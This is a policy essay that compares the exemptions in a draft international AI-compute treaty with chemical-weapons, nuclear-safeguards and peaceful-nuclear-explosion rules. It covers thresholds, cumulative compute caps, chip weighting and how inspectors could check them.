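The one-tonne figure is older than the convention. American and Soviet proposals of the early 1980s already used it, and it remained through a decade of argument about almost everything else. Its defenders usually argue that a tonne is too little to fight a war with. It is a very generous estimate of what research needs. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) said that states had withdrawn 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from weapons stockpiles for permitted purposes over 26 years, or about 110 kilograms a year for all the states with stockpiles combined. Some of these states also made new agent, so the figure doesn't include all their use, but it suggests that few programmes came close to the one-tonne limit.

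A quantity too small to be useful to an army can still be dangerous. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with a few litres of impure sarin. The negotiators were most worried about armies, so they chose a limit to suit that danger and relied on the requirement of justification to keep actual amounts lower. Scher and colleagues also chose their threshold with the danger in mind, and set it low enough to ban a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. If an exemption lets some runs exceed that threshold, the limit for those runs has to be set on another basis, and scientific need is the natural one.

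The OPCW has no right to declarations from the undeclared laboratories, so it cannot know how many there are, and Part VI doesn't limit their number. But whatever they make counts towards the national limit of one tonne, so a government can't honestly vouch for its total unless it keeps track of them.

Britain does this with licences. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 11 organisations received a licence in 2025 to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, and two of these were allowed to produce them. Only one British organisation appears in Britain's Schedule 1 declarations to the OPCW, so most of the 11, and perhaps all of them, work without OPCW inspection. They must still report their production and use to the British government every year.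 A few uses need no licence, partly to avoid burdening medical research.

Weight is also a crude measure of danger. A hundred grams of the cancer drug is a modest medical supply, while the same amount of VX could in principle kill thousands of people. A hundred grams is also more than enough for inventing something new, because chemists can make and study an unfamiliar compound with very little material. The nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 came from a family that was not yet on Schedule 1, though the parties soon added it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Russia is not among the 24 states that declared Schedule 1 facilities for 2026. Limits on declared sites would have done little to stop whoever made the poison, because those limits apply only where a government admits to doing the work.

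There is still a good case for exempting small laboratories. If every university chemist who made a few milligrams of a Schedule 1 chemical needed a facility agreement and international inspections, many would drop the work, and the OPCW would spend its time inspecting laboratories that hold very little. The convention also excludes the most worrying activity, research on defences against chemical weapons, from the exemption.

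The case is weaker for computing because small training runs are more useful to someone trying to cheat. Developers usually test a new training method on small models before using it on large ones. A team could run thousands of unreported experiments below 10²² FLOP and find a method that makes a later banned run much cheaper. The British arrangement looks like a sensible compromise. Universities would report small runs to their own government once a year in a few lines, and the government would pass on only the total.

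### Plans and accounts

For the larger sites, Part VI requires one declaration before the work and another after it. At least 180 days before a new single small-scale facility opens, the state must give the OPCW its precise location, a technical description, diagrams and an inventory of equipment. Changes need the same notice. At least 90 days before each new year, the state declares which Schedule 1 chemicals it expects to make at the site, how much and why. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports the production methods and amounts, the raw materials used, what the site consumed and for what purpose, and what arrived or left. It also reports the largest quantity stored at any time during the year, which inspectors need to check compliance with the ceiling on holdings.

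An inspector with both documents can compare the plan with the account, and the account with the chemicals in stock, so a cheat has to keep all three consistent. The 10-kilogram facilities follow nearly the same timetable, but their plans must also say when production will take place. This requirement would be useful for computing too, because an inspector who knows the dates of a training run can visit while it is going on.

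An annual plan for exempt computing would list each large run with its aim, data, expected size and dates. A later account would give the FLOP actually used, including failed and restarted runs. Large scientific projects could meet this requirement. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme already awards time on the department's biggest machines one year at a time, based on written proposals. Smaller groups often decide what to run only weeks ahead, so they could hardly give notice in September of a run the following August. A facility could include a reserve of computing for such runs in its plan and itemise the runs afterwards.

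Governments are often late with these forms. The deadline for the 2026 plans was 2 October 2025, and the OPCW lists three of the 24 states as missing it: Finland by 11 days, Serbia by 26 and Belgium by 34. Of the 102 states that filed accounts of past activities in 2024, 76 did so on time. Nobody treats a late form as evidence of a nerve agent programme. Lateness could cause more alarm under the AI draft, which presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An exemption written into that draft would need a rule for late paperwork, such as a month's grace in which the site pauses exempt training and nobody alleges a violation.

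### Facility agreements and visits

Each declared Schedule 1 site also has a facility agreement that details how inspections will work there. The state and the OPCW negotiate it from a standard model. A new site can't start operating until they have concluded one, so a government that wants its laboratory running has a reason not to delay the talks.

This part of the convention would transfer to computing with little change. A shared supercomputer may hold patient records, unpublished results and commercial code, and in a few countries the laboratory that runs it also simulates nuclear weapons. An agreement would settle beforehand which logs inspectors may read, who accompanies them and which parts of the machine they may not access, so that operators and inspectors would not argue about this when the inspectors arrive.

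At the single small-scale facility, inspectors check that the state has declared its quantities correctly and that the total stays within a tonne. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they must also check that nobody is making an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the amounts fit the stated need, and that nobody has diverted the product. The most likely reason for the extra checks at sites with a lower limit is that Part VI limits the equipment only at the single small-scale facility. Where inspectors know that a plant can't make much, they can mostly just check quantities. Computing sites could similarly choose between a small machine with a simple check of the totals and a large one with a close examination of each project.

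At the end of 2024 there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries, all open to inspection. The OPCW inspected 11 of them that year, or 39 percent, which took 229 inspector days, or about 21 per inspection. Inspectors have visited Britain's single small-scale facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory, every second year since 2013.

The convention calls this "systematic verification" but sets no minimum number of visits. Frequency depends on the risk at each site and, in practice, on money and circumstances. Across the whole chemical industry, the OPCW carried out 241 inspections a year until 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for a return to 241. In a normal year, inspectors mostly find poor paperwork. The 200 inspections in 2024 left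 no unresolved doubts about compliance, although 11 found issues that needed more attention and 108 ended with a request for fuller declarations.

Visiting a computing facility every two years would be nearly useless. The university's enzyme model would take three weeks to train, so a violator could start and finish dozens of such runs between visits. Part VI also provides for monitoring with on-site instruments, and an AI agreement would have to rely on such monitoring much more than the Convention does.

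The number of sites is a further difficulty. The OPCW can visit two-fifths of the Schedule 1 facilities each year because there are only 28. It also receives declarations on 4,617 plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, and in 2024 it inspected 137 of those, about 3 percent of the plants open to inspection. The AI draft would register every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. If that came to 2,000 scientific sites, inspecting them as often and as thoroughly as Schedule 1 facilities would take around 16,000 inspector days a year, more than four times what the OPCW used for all its work in 2024. Unless exempt training is restricted to a much shorter list of sites, an AI inspectorate will end up inspecting closer to 3 percent of them each year.

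### Shipments

A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party, for one of the four purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. A later exception to this rule covers tiny medical shipments of saxitoxin. Both governments also declare the transfer after the end of the year, so the two declarations can be checked against each other.

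Double reporting of Schedule 1 transfers seems to work well. Seventeen states declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had reported 28 of them. The record is much worse for the less dangerous chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3, where 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to need declaring showed discrepancies. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the stricter system, since a few dozen small parcels are easier to track than thousands of tonnes of industrial trade. Still, it suggests that double reporting is practical when the items are few and both sides give notice.

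Chips could follow the same procedure, since they are physical objects with serial numbers and the AI draft already requires 14 days' notice before they are moved. The weights of an exempt model are a harder case because a country can give away a copy and keep the original, so a stocktake would not reveal the transfer as it would with sarin.

A ban on sharing exempt models would also disrupt ordinary science. The Arc Institute published the weights of Evo 2, its large DNA model, so that any biologist could download them. If such a model needed an exemption, foreign partners might have to use it remotely while the weights stayed at the registered facility. This would hurt researchers who want to modify the model, and the ban makes sense only for models that some recipients could use to do harm.

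### Small vessels and unlinked chips

The most distinctive rule in Part VI limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up for continuous operation, in which raw materials flow in and product flows out without a break, so workers have to fill a vessel, run the reaction, empty it and start again.

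A determined government could still exceed the tonne within these limits. Suppose a tenth of the vessel volume comes out as finished agent. One round in all 500 litres would then give about 50 kilograms, so twenty rounds would make a tonne, possibly within weeks. But even a round every day of the year would make only about 18 tonnes, whereas the United States alone declared a stockpile of nearly 28,000 tonnes. The vessel limit therefore prevents a sudden large breach, and a slower one gives inspectors more chances to notice the extra deliveries, waste and night shifts.

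Inspectors can also check the rule without taking anyone's word for it. They check the vessels during their first visit to a new site, and a vessel's volume doesn't change after they leave. Flasks of 5 litres or less don't count towards the total, so a room full of them would count as zero litres. This loophole matters little, because somebody would have to tend each flask separately.

A draft American export rule from March 2026 came closest to setting a vessel limit for computing. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked to others in a cluster. A buyer of up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government, and one that wanted up to 200,000 might also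 have to admit American officials.

The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). An official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The software condition was therefore never tried, but the idea deserves attention.

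How tight the limit would have been depends on which connections the software would have blocked, which the press reports leave unclear. The small tier went up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls*. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If the software had kept every chip separate, a buyer would have needed almost 13 years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on a single chip, and the limit would have been a real counterpart to the 100-litre vessel. If it had only stopped the installation from connecting to other installations, the 1,000 chips together could have finished in under five days, and the limit would have been about 150 times the 16 H100-equivalents at which the AI draft starts to require monitoring.

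Software is also easier to change than a steel vessel. The buyer controls the machine, so a government that wanted to cheat could hire people to remove the restriction. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, suggested in 2024 that chipmakers could build a similar limit into the hardware, so that a chip would exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. A hardware limit would be harder to remove, but it would not apply to chips already in use.

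Slow connections may be enough for some training. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model with ten billion weights over the ordinary internet, using machines on three continents. Computers, unlike chemical vessels, can be combined at a distance, so a limit on linking them has to cover slow links too, or inspectors have to look for separate machines working on the same job. The AI draft wisely includes chips that work on one job in its definition of a group of chips, though inspectors can see a cable more easily than they can tell whether chips are working on the same job.

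An anti-clustering rule would also hurt scientists who aren't training AI models. A large climate simulation divides the atmosphere among thousands of chips, each of which must constantly exchange results with its neighbours, so it needs fast links as much as a large training run does. The rule would barely affect work that splits into independent pieces, such as testing a million molecules one at a time. Unlinked chips would therefore suit a university laboratory screening molecules but would be useless to a weather service.

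### Machines built for something else

A vessel limit for exempt training could be a limit on the size of the machine. A cluster of 256 H100-equivalents would train the university's enzyme model, at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about three months. If the operators cheated and used the whole cluster for a single year-long run, they would reach 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is eight times the threshold for the draft's ban and not quite three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That would be a serious violation, but it could not go much further, and inspectors would have a year to find it.

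Existing scientific machines are very different from this. JUPITER, the European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 chips roughly as powerful as the H100, enough to perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP in half a day. No proposed exempt training run needs a machine that large. JUPITER is that large because it runs simulations and other computationally demanding work, much of which the training ban wouldn't cover.

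In chemistry, the amount of permitted production determines how large a plant is needed. A defence laboratory that needs a few kilograms of nerve agent can make them in small vessels without much inconvenience. Running an exempt protein model on JUPITER is more like making those few kilograms in a commercial pesticide factory, which the convention forbids. It confines Schedule 1 production to a few small facilities and covers large commercial plants separately, through declarations and occasional inspections for signs of banned production.

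An AI agreement could divide the work in the same way. Each country would put its exempt training on one or more small dedicated clusters, with a fixed number of chips and no fast connection to anything else. The large machines would do simulation and data analysis and could train only models below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would check these machines for training runs above that limit. At 2025 prices, 256 H100s cost around $8 million, a small part of the budget for a national supercomputer.

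Scientists would have reasonable complaints about this. A run would take three months instead of a few days, so they might wait months to discover a mistake in the data. Climate researchers, who often train models on the output of their own simulations, would have to move enormous files between machines. Many scientists would also object to queuing for a small cluster when a much better machine is next door. A larger dedicated cluster would ease these problems, but each added chip would also shorten the time needed to cheat.

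Separate clusters would leave the large machines as powerful as before, and the chemical precedent is less reassuring for those machines because they are easier to repurpose than a factory. A government would probably need months to refit a pesticide factory to make nerve agent, with new equipment and protection for the workers, and inspectors might see the changes. But the operators of a supercomputer could switch from simulating the climate to training a banned model by submitting a different job.

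## Counting small amounts together

The operators of a supercomputer could also train a banned model by splitting the training into runs too small to need a report. A cap on the total would prevent this, but drafters would have to decide which runs to add together and how to add up work done on different kinds of chip. The one-tonne ceiling in the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to the combined weight of the chemicals, whichever they are. Nuclear inspectors have used a subtler rule since the 1970s.

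### One kilogram of unlike materials

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material and inspects it to check that nobody diverts it from peaceful use to bombs, a system known as safeguards. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements with countries that have given up nuclear weapons, includes several exemptions, three of which depend on the type of material or its use. These three cover a few grams in an instrument's sensor, material in products such as alloys and ceramics, and plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, which is too hot to be practical in a bomb.

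The fourth exemption depends only on quantity. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram in total of "special fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. If the state stays within the limit, the agency must agree, whatever the material is for. But because the state has to ask, the agency knows how much is exempt. In the United States, the federal government makes the request, not the laboratory, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*. This makes sense for any national cap, since only the government can know how much of the allowance is left.

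A kilogram of plutonium counts as a kilogram. For uranium, the counted weight depends on the enrichment, which is essentially the share of the metal that is uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. At 20 percent enrichment and above, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment. Below 20 percent, it multiplies by five times the square of the enrichment. Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent therefore count as 10 × 5 × 0.05², or 0.125 kilograms.

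| Material | What 10 kg counts as | Amount that uses up the whole kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 5 percent | 0.125 kg | 80 kg |
| Uranium at 19.75 percent | 1.95 kg | 5.1 kg |
| Uranium at 90 percent | 9 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Plutonium | 10 kg | 1 kg |

Above 20 percent enrichment, the rule counts the full weight of the uranium-235. Below that, each gram of uranium-235 counts for less as the enrichment falls, presumably because a state would have to enrich the material further before it could build a bomb. At 5 percent, each gram counts as a quarter of a gram. The factor of five makes the two formulas give the same answer at exactly 20 percent, so a state gains almost nothing by keeping its uranium slightly below that level.

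Natural uranium has a separate limit of ten tonnes, which doesn't count towards the one-kilogram limit. Ten tonnes contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235, enough in principle for one or two bombs. The limit can be this high because the state would first have to enrich the uranium in a plant that it would have to open to inspectors. Someone who trains a model by adding up small amounts of computation doesn't need to take the result to a comparable facility.

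The IAEA also reapplies safeguards to exempt material if a state wants to process or store it with safeguarded material. Otherwise inspectors could not tell which part of a mixed batch was exempt, and a state could blame any shortage on the exempt part. An AI agreement could use almost the same rule. If a laboratory took a model from an unreported run and continued training it at a registered facility, the earlier computation would count as part of the new run.

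The one-kilogram limit applies to each country separately. The IAEA's planning figure for a first plutonium bomb is 8 kilograms, so eight countries that secretly pooled their exempt plutonium would have enough. Export rules for nuclear material have a similar weakness. Under the IAEA's *INFCIRC/209/Rev.4*, which describes the export procedures of a group of supplier countries, a government may disregard its exports to any one country if they total less than 50 "effective grams" of special fissionable material in a calendar year. Each government counts only its own exports, so twenty suppliers could send one country nearly a thousand effective grams in a year. A single supplier could also send almost 50 in December and the same again in January.

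The effective gram shows why a treaty has to define its units. For enriched uranium, it is normally calculated by multiplying the weight by the square of the enrichment, without the factor of five used for the exemption. Ten kilograms of uranium at 5 percent enrichment therefore count as 125 grams towards the exemption but only 25 effective grams for export.

### Resuming a small run

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Together, these chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, 5 × 10²³ in a year and 10²⁴ in two years.

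Training software regularly saves the weights in case a chip fails, and it can restart from any saved copy. A team could therefore stop just short of 10²² FLOP, declare the run finished, and start a "new" run from the saved weights. After about a hundred of these weekly runs, the team would have trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP without ever filing a report.

The draft would treat all hundred runs as training, because its definition includes further training of an existing model. But its limits apply to each run, and it doesn't specify when a resumed run becomes a new one. The separate limit on post-training has the same gap. Eleven post-training runs of 9.5 × 10²² FLOP would each be under the 10²³ limit but would together exceed 10²⁴.

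Scher and colleagues chose sixteen chips partly because a run that takes two years is "somewhat impractical". That is probably true for a government in a hurry, but less so for a patient one. Scientists could also exceed the limit without planning to. A biology group that retrains its protein model every month on newly published sequences may not know how much computation has gone into the current version since a student started it three years earlier.

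### Combining separate clusters

Two clusters that each use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model produce two smaller models, which may have learned much the same things, rather than one model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Averaging the weights of models that started from different random weights usually gives a model worse than either. Adding up all the training in a country would therefore overstate the largest model that anyone there could have built.

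Clusters can nevertheless contribute to one model by taking turns. The first trains for a week and sends the weights to the second, which continues from there. The handover loses almost no progress, but taking turns saves no time because only one cluster trains at a time. A hundred laboratories with sixteen H100s each would still need two years.

To save time, the clusters have to train simultaneously and synchronize their copies of the model. Ordinary training synchronizes them after every adjustment of the weights, which requires very fast links. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site makes about 500 adjustments before exchanging results. For a model with ten billion weights, each exchange is about 20 gigabytes and takes less than three minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second. If fifty clusters of sixteen H100s worked this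 way without losing efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, or in a month at half the efficiency.

Laboratories can also start from the same partly trained model, train their copies on different data, and average the results. This works much better than averaging unrelated models, though the combined model generally isn't as good as one trained on all the data with the same total computation.

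A DiLoCo team could keep its clusters in different places and link them at less than 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the AI draft counts linked machines as one group. Inspectors would then have to show that the clusters were working on one job. To make distributed training harder, the draft also limits an unmonitored group's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so this is enough for a model with up to 80 billion weights. Meta used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and a model of that size would need only a tenth of the permitted memory. The limit therefore restricts a model's size but does little to stop a team from training a small model for a very long time.

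### Choosing what to add up

A cumulative cap can add up computation in several ways, and each requires different records.

| Count by | What the total includes | Records needed | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | One process from start to stop | FLOP used in each run | Stop and restart |
| Chain of models | All the training that led to the current weights | Every model's ancestors and the FLOP used at each step | Hide an ancestor |
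| Facility | All training at one site | Chip register and hours of use | Move the weights to another site |
| Operator | All training by one organisation, wherever it happens | Accounts, rentals and ownership | Set up another organisation |
| Country | All exempt training under one government | Reports from every operator | Use machines or partners abroad |

Counting by chain tracks the danger most closely. Suppose a laboratory trains a protein model with 4 × 10²³ FLOP and gives it to two partners, each of which trains it for another 3 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing each partner's model to 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the partners then merge their models, the total for the merged model is 4 × 10²³ + 3 × 10²³ + 3 × 10²³ = 10²⁴ FLOP, which reaches the ban's threshold. The original training counts only once because the laboratory did it only once.

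A chain total must never expire. The IAEA can close some of its accounts because safeguards end once nuclear material is consumed or too diluted to use. But if a laboratory deleted a model, inspectors could hardly confirm that no copy survived. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires operators to keep records for at least five years, which would be too short because somebody might resume training an old model after that.

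Many models that predate the agreement already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so counting their whole history would ban any further training. The draft's separate post-training limit avoids this by starting the count at zero. A chain rule could also start at zero if it then added up everything done to the model after the agreement took effect.

To keep such a count, operators would record which weights each job started from and which it produced. They wouldn't need to hand over the weights, because software can compute a short fingerprint of a file, and an inspector could match the fingerprint from the end of one job with the one from the start of the next. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so if a job's starting weights matched no earlier record, the operator would have to explain where they came from. A team that claimed to have started from scratch could give the inspector the settings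 that generated its random starting weights, and the inspector could regenerate them.

The job log that Dean and Larsen propose for AI companies would provide part of this, but it has a field for the model only when a job runs one. A treaty log would need that field for training jobs too.

Counting by facility is cruder, but it requires much less trust in the operator. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they were busy can calculate the most training they could have done. The natural unit is the H100-hour, one hour's work by one H100-equivalent. At the draft's assumed speed, an H100-hour is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours and 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000. An unusually efficient team would get more computation out of each hour, but at most twice as much, because the calculation assumes the chips run at half their capacity.

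Counting by operator mostly helps to catch an organisation that spreads one project over several sites. It depends on knowing who controls whom, which is easy for a university with five clusters but difficult for a chain of companies. Governments would compare national totals with each other.

Small jobs need not each require a report. Under the IAEA model agreement, a state may combine tiny amounts, such as samples for analysis, into one entry. The Additional Protocol, a later safeguards agreement that most countries have accepted, has a similar rule for uranium that isn't yet pure enough to make fuel. A state reports each location that holds more than ten tonnes. For locations with one to ten tonnes, it reports only a national total, and only if that total exceeds ten tonnes. In a computing version, laboratories that used less than 10²¹ FLOP a year would report nothing, since sixteen H100s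 can do that much in less than a day. Those that used between 10²¹ and 10²² would report to their own government, which would pass on the total once it exceeded, say, 10²⁴.

The IAEA's reporting timetable for nuclear material would be too slow for larger machines. States have until 30 days after the end of the month to report changes in their stocks, and a machine with 1,000 H100-equivalents could train several models with 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Annual caps would also split a run from October to March between two allowances. A rolling twelve-month total would be better, but it should be used only for facilities, operators and countries. For a chain of models, compute can be added up without a time limit.

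### Small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to testing a national cap on computing with an exemption for small buyers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have capped most countries' imports of advanced chips at about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country in total from 2025 to 2027. The cap would not have applied to a group of close allies, or to countries such as China that faced stricter rules. Companies that met security conditions could have obtained more chips under a separate scheme.

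Small orders did not count towards that cap. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, put the limit at 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" per buyer per calendar year, or 1,700 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security described these quantities as well below what it takes to train the most advanced models. This was reasonable for the models the rule targeted, since its controls on model weights started at 10²⁶ FLOP and 1,700 H100s would need nearly two years to reach that. But they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The AI treaty leaves a similar margin, since sixteen H100s would also need two years to reach its much lower threshold.

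The small-order exception had some protection against splitting large orders. It didn't cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country, and buyers had to notify the bureau when they reached their limit. But it didn't limit the number of buyers. Thirty universities with 1,700 chips each would have imported 51,000 in one year, more than the national cap allowed in three years, and none of those chips would have counted toward the cap. A single buyer could also have ordered 1,700 chips in December and 1,700 more in January.

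In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody found out how many buyers would have used the exception. Its purpose was sound, because a hospital that wants a few dozen chips shouldn't have to compete for a national quota. But the rule could have counted small orders toward the total without making any buyer wait for a licence. Sellers could have reported them once a quarter, and the bureau could have deducted them from the quota.

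A later American rule counts small orders toward a cap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to export certain chips to China or Macau must show that its exports of a product there are no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. The comparison covers everything since the product first went on sale, so a company can't avoid the cap by splitting an order or waiting for a new year. The permitted amount grows with American sales, and each product has its own limit. That suits a rule meant to keep the United States ahead, but a treaty that has to limit what a country can build would need a fixed total across all products.

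### Weighting unlike chips

The H100-equivalent lets different chips be counted together, roughly as the uranium formula does for uranium at different levels of enrichment. Officials calculate a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 15,824 in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic it is about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score hardly changes. An older Nvidia chip, the A100, scores 4,992 and so counts as 0.32 of an H100.

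The treaty draft has a similar safeguard for counting the operations in a run. The operator counts the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a team can't halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

Chipmakers can design around a limit based on a single score. American rules imposed tighter controls on some chips with a score of 2,400 or more, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of 2,368. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has more memory than an H100, which makes it good at running large models. The 2026 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore also limits how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, so the score doesn't depend only on what the seller reports.

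The AI draft requires monitoring for any group of chips that exceeds a limit on either speed or memory. The two limits give very different results when applied to the manufacturers' figures.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by speed | Most chips unmonitored, by speed | Most chips unmonitored, by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 50 | 16 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 106 | 13 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
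| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.3 | 12 | 5 |

Using the stricter limit is cautious, but it would cover many old university machines. A department with 24 A100s would have to register them because of their memory, even though the chips would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. For a cap on training, speed is the better measure, since it determines how much computation a machine can do in a year. Memory is more useful for deciding which groups of chips to inspect.

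Scientists may find both measures odd, because many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which the score largely ignores. A chip that is excellent for climate models may therefore get a low score. This is right for an agreement about training AI, but it would be unfair if governments used the same score to share out scientific computing.

It would be safer to count every chip at full weight than to discount chips that have no fast links to each other, the way low-enriched uranium is discounted. Unlinked chips are less useful for a large run, but their owner may need only cables and a few days' work to link them. A state with uranium at 5 percent, by contrast, needs a running enrichment plant to turn it into bomb material. With a discount of three-quarters, a country could fill its quota with four times as many unlinked chips and then connect them. The discount would help laboratories that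 only screen molecules one at a time, but it would be safer to give them simpler paperwork instead.

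## Observing a single large event: the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty

Caps and accounts suit facilities that carry out many ordinary training runs. A scientific group may occasionally want to do one run far above the usual limit, and other governments will probably want to watch it rather than wait for the next annual report. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They had agreed to limit the size of their nuclear weapon tests, but both wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for engineering. Their Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty sets out who may watch such an explosion, what they may measure and what the host may keep secret.

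### Why the limit on weapon tests needed a companion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, but Article III leaves peaceful explosions, such as those used to dig canals, to a later agreement. According to the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*, there is no essential difference between the technology of nuclear weapons and that of peaceful nuclear explosives. Without further rules, the United States or the Soviet Union could have tested a 500-kiloton warhead and declared it a peaceful explosion. The Ford administration therefore held the 1974 treaty back from the Senate until it had a satisfactory agreement on peaceful explosions, according to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976).

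The two governments avoided some arguments about motives by classifying explosions by location. Each named its weapon test sites. Any underground explosion at one of those sites counts as a weapon test, even if its purpose is peaceful, and any explosion elsewhere has to meet the rules for peaceful ones. Neither country can reclassify an explosion afterwards. Location is also easier to check than purpose, because seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can locate a large explosion.

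According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty opened for signature*, American planners came close to digging a harbour in Alaska with nuclear charges and also considered a second canal across Central America. Soviet engineers used them to put out burning gas wells and make underground storage chambers. In 1971 they set off three charges at once on the route of a planned canal, which would have needed a couple of hundred more. Canals were the main reason for wanting groups of explosions, since a row of charges fired together digs a trench.

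By the time the talks began in October 1974, only the Soviet Union was still actively interested in peaceful nuclear explosions. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976) reported that American research had found no use that was technically feasible and economically worthwhile, and that the United States had no plans for further experiments. American negotiators were therefore writing rules mainly for Soviet explosions, and intrusive terms would place very little burden on their own side.

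### What the treaty allows

Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *PNE Treaty* (1976) on 28 May. It limits each explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for a weapon test, so a state gains no extra yield by moving a test off its test site. A group of explosions may total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeds 150, the host (the country carrying out the explosions) must arrange them so that the other side can identify each one and determine its yield. The treaty left larger single explosions for the two governments to consider later.

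The treaty also bans any explosion that "does not carry out a peaceful application". In an agreed statement of 13 May 1976, the two governments specified two things that do not count as a peaceful application. One is development testing of nuclear explosives, so even a device designed only for digging canals must be tested at a weapon test site, under the weapons treaty. The other is attaching facilities, instruments or procedures to a peaceful explosion if they relate only to testing weapons or their effects.

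The rule on instruments is especially useful because observers can apply it without seeing the device. If they found equipment at a canal site for measuring how a blast damages missile parts, that would be evidence of a violation. An exemption for computing could copy both exclusions. It would not cover runs whose purpose is to develop training methods for general-purpose AI, and it would forbid attaching tools that only such work needs. For example, training a DNA model does not require software that grades legal essays or computer programs.

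### When several explosions count as one

Distant seismic instruments register only the total yield of a group of explosions. Suppose the Soviet Union declared three simultaneous explosions of 100 kilotons each. An American station would record about 300 kilotons, but it would record much the same from one explosion of 280 kilotons and two of 10. The group could therefore hide a weapon test nearly twice the 150-kiloton limit. The extra requirements start at a total of 150 kilotons because no explosion in a group at or below that total can break the limit.

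The treaty therefore had to define a group. Explosions belong to the same group if no more than five seconds pass between one and the next, and if straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each can connect all the points where the devices lie. Because the distance limit applies to each line, ten devices in a row could span 360 kilometres and still be one group.

The two figures are consistent, since seismic waves travel through rock at roughly 6 to 8 kilometres per second and so take about five to seven seconds to cover 40 kilometres. Explosions closer together than this would probably be hard to distinguish from far away. If the host waits longer than five seconds between explosions, each counts separately and has its own limit, but distant stations have a better chance of measuring each one.

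The problem also arises in computing. Suppose an institute declares fifty DNA models of 2 × 10²³ FLOP each and trains them side by side for a little over three weeks, each on its own 100 H100-equivalents. In the same time, it could instead link all 5,000 chips and train one model with 10²⁵ FLOP. An electricity meter outside the building would show nearly the same reading in both cases, even though the single model is at ten times the threshold for a ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues and each of the fifty smaller models is below it.

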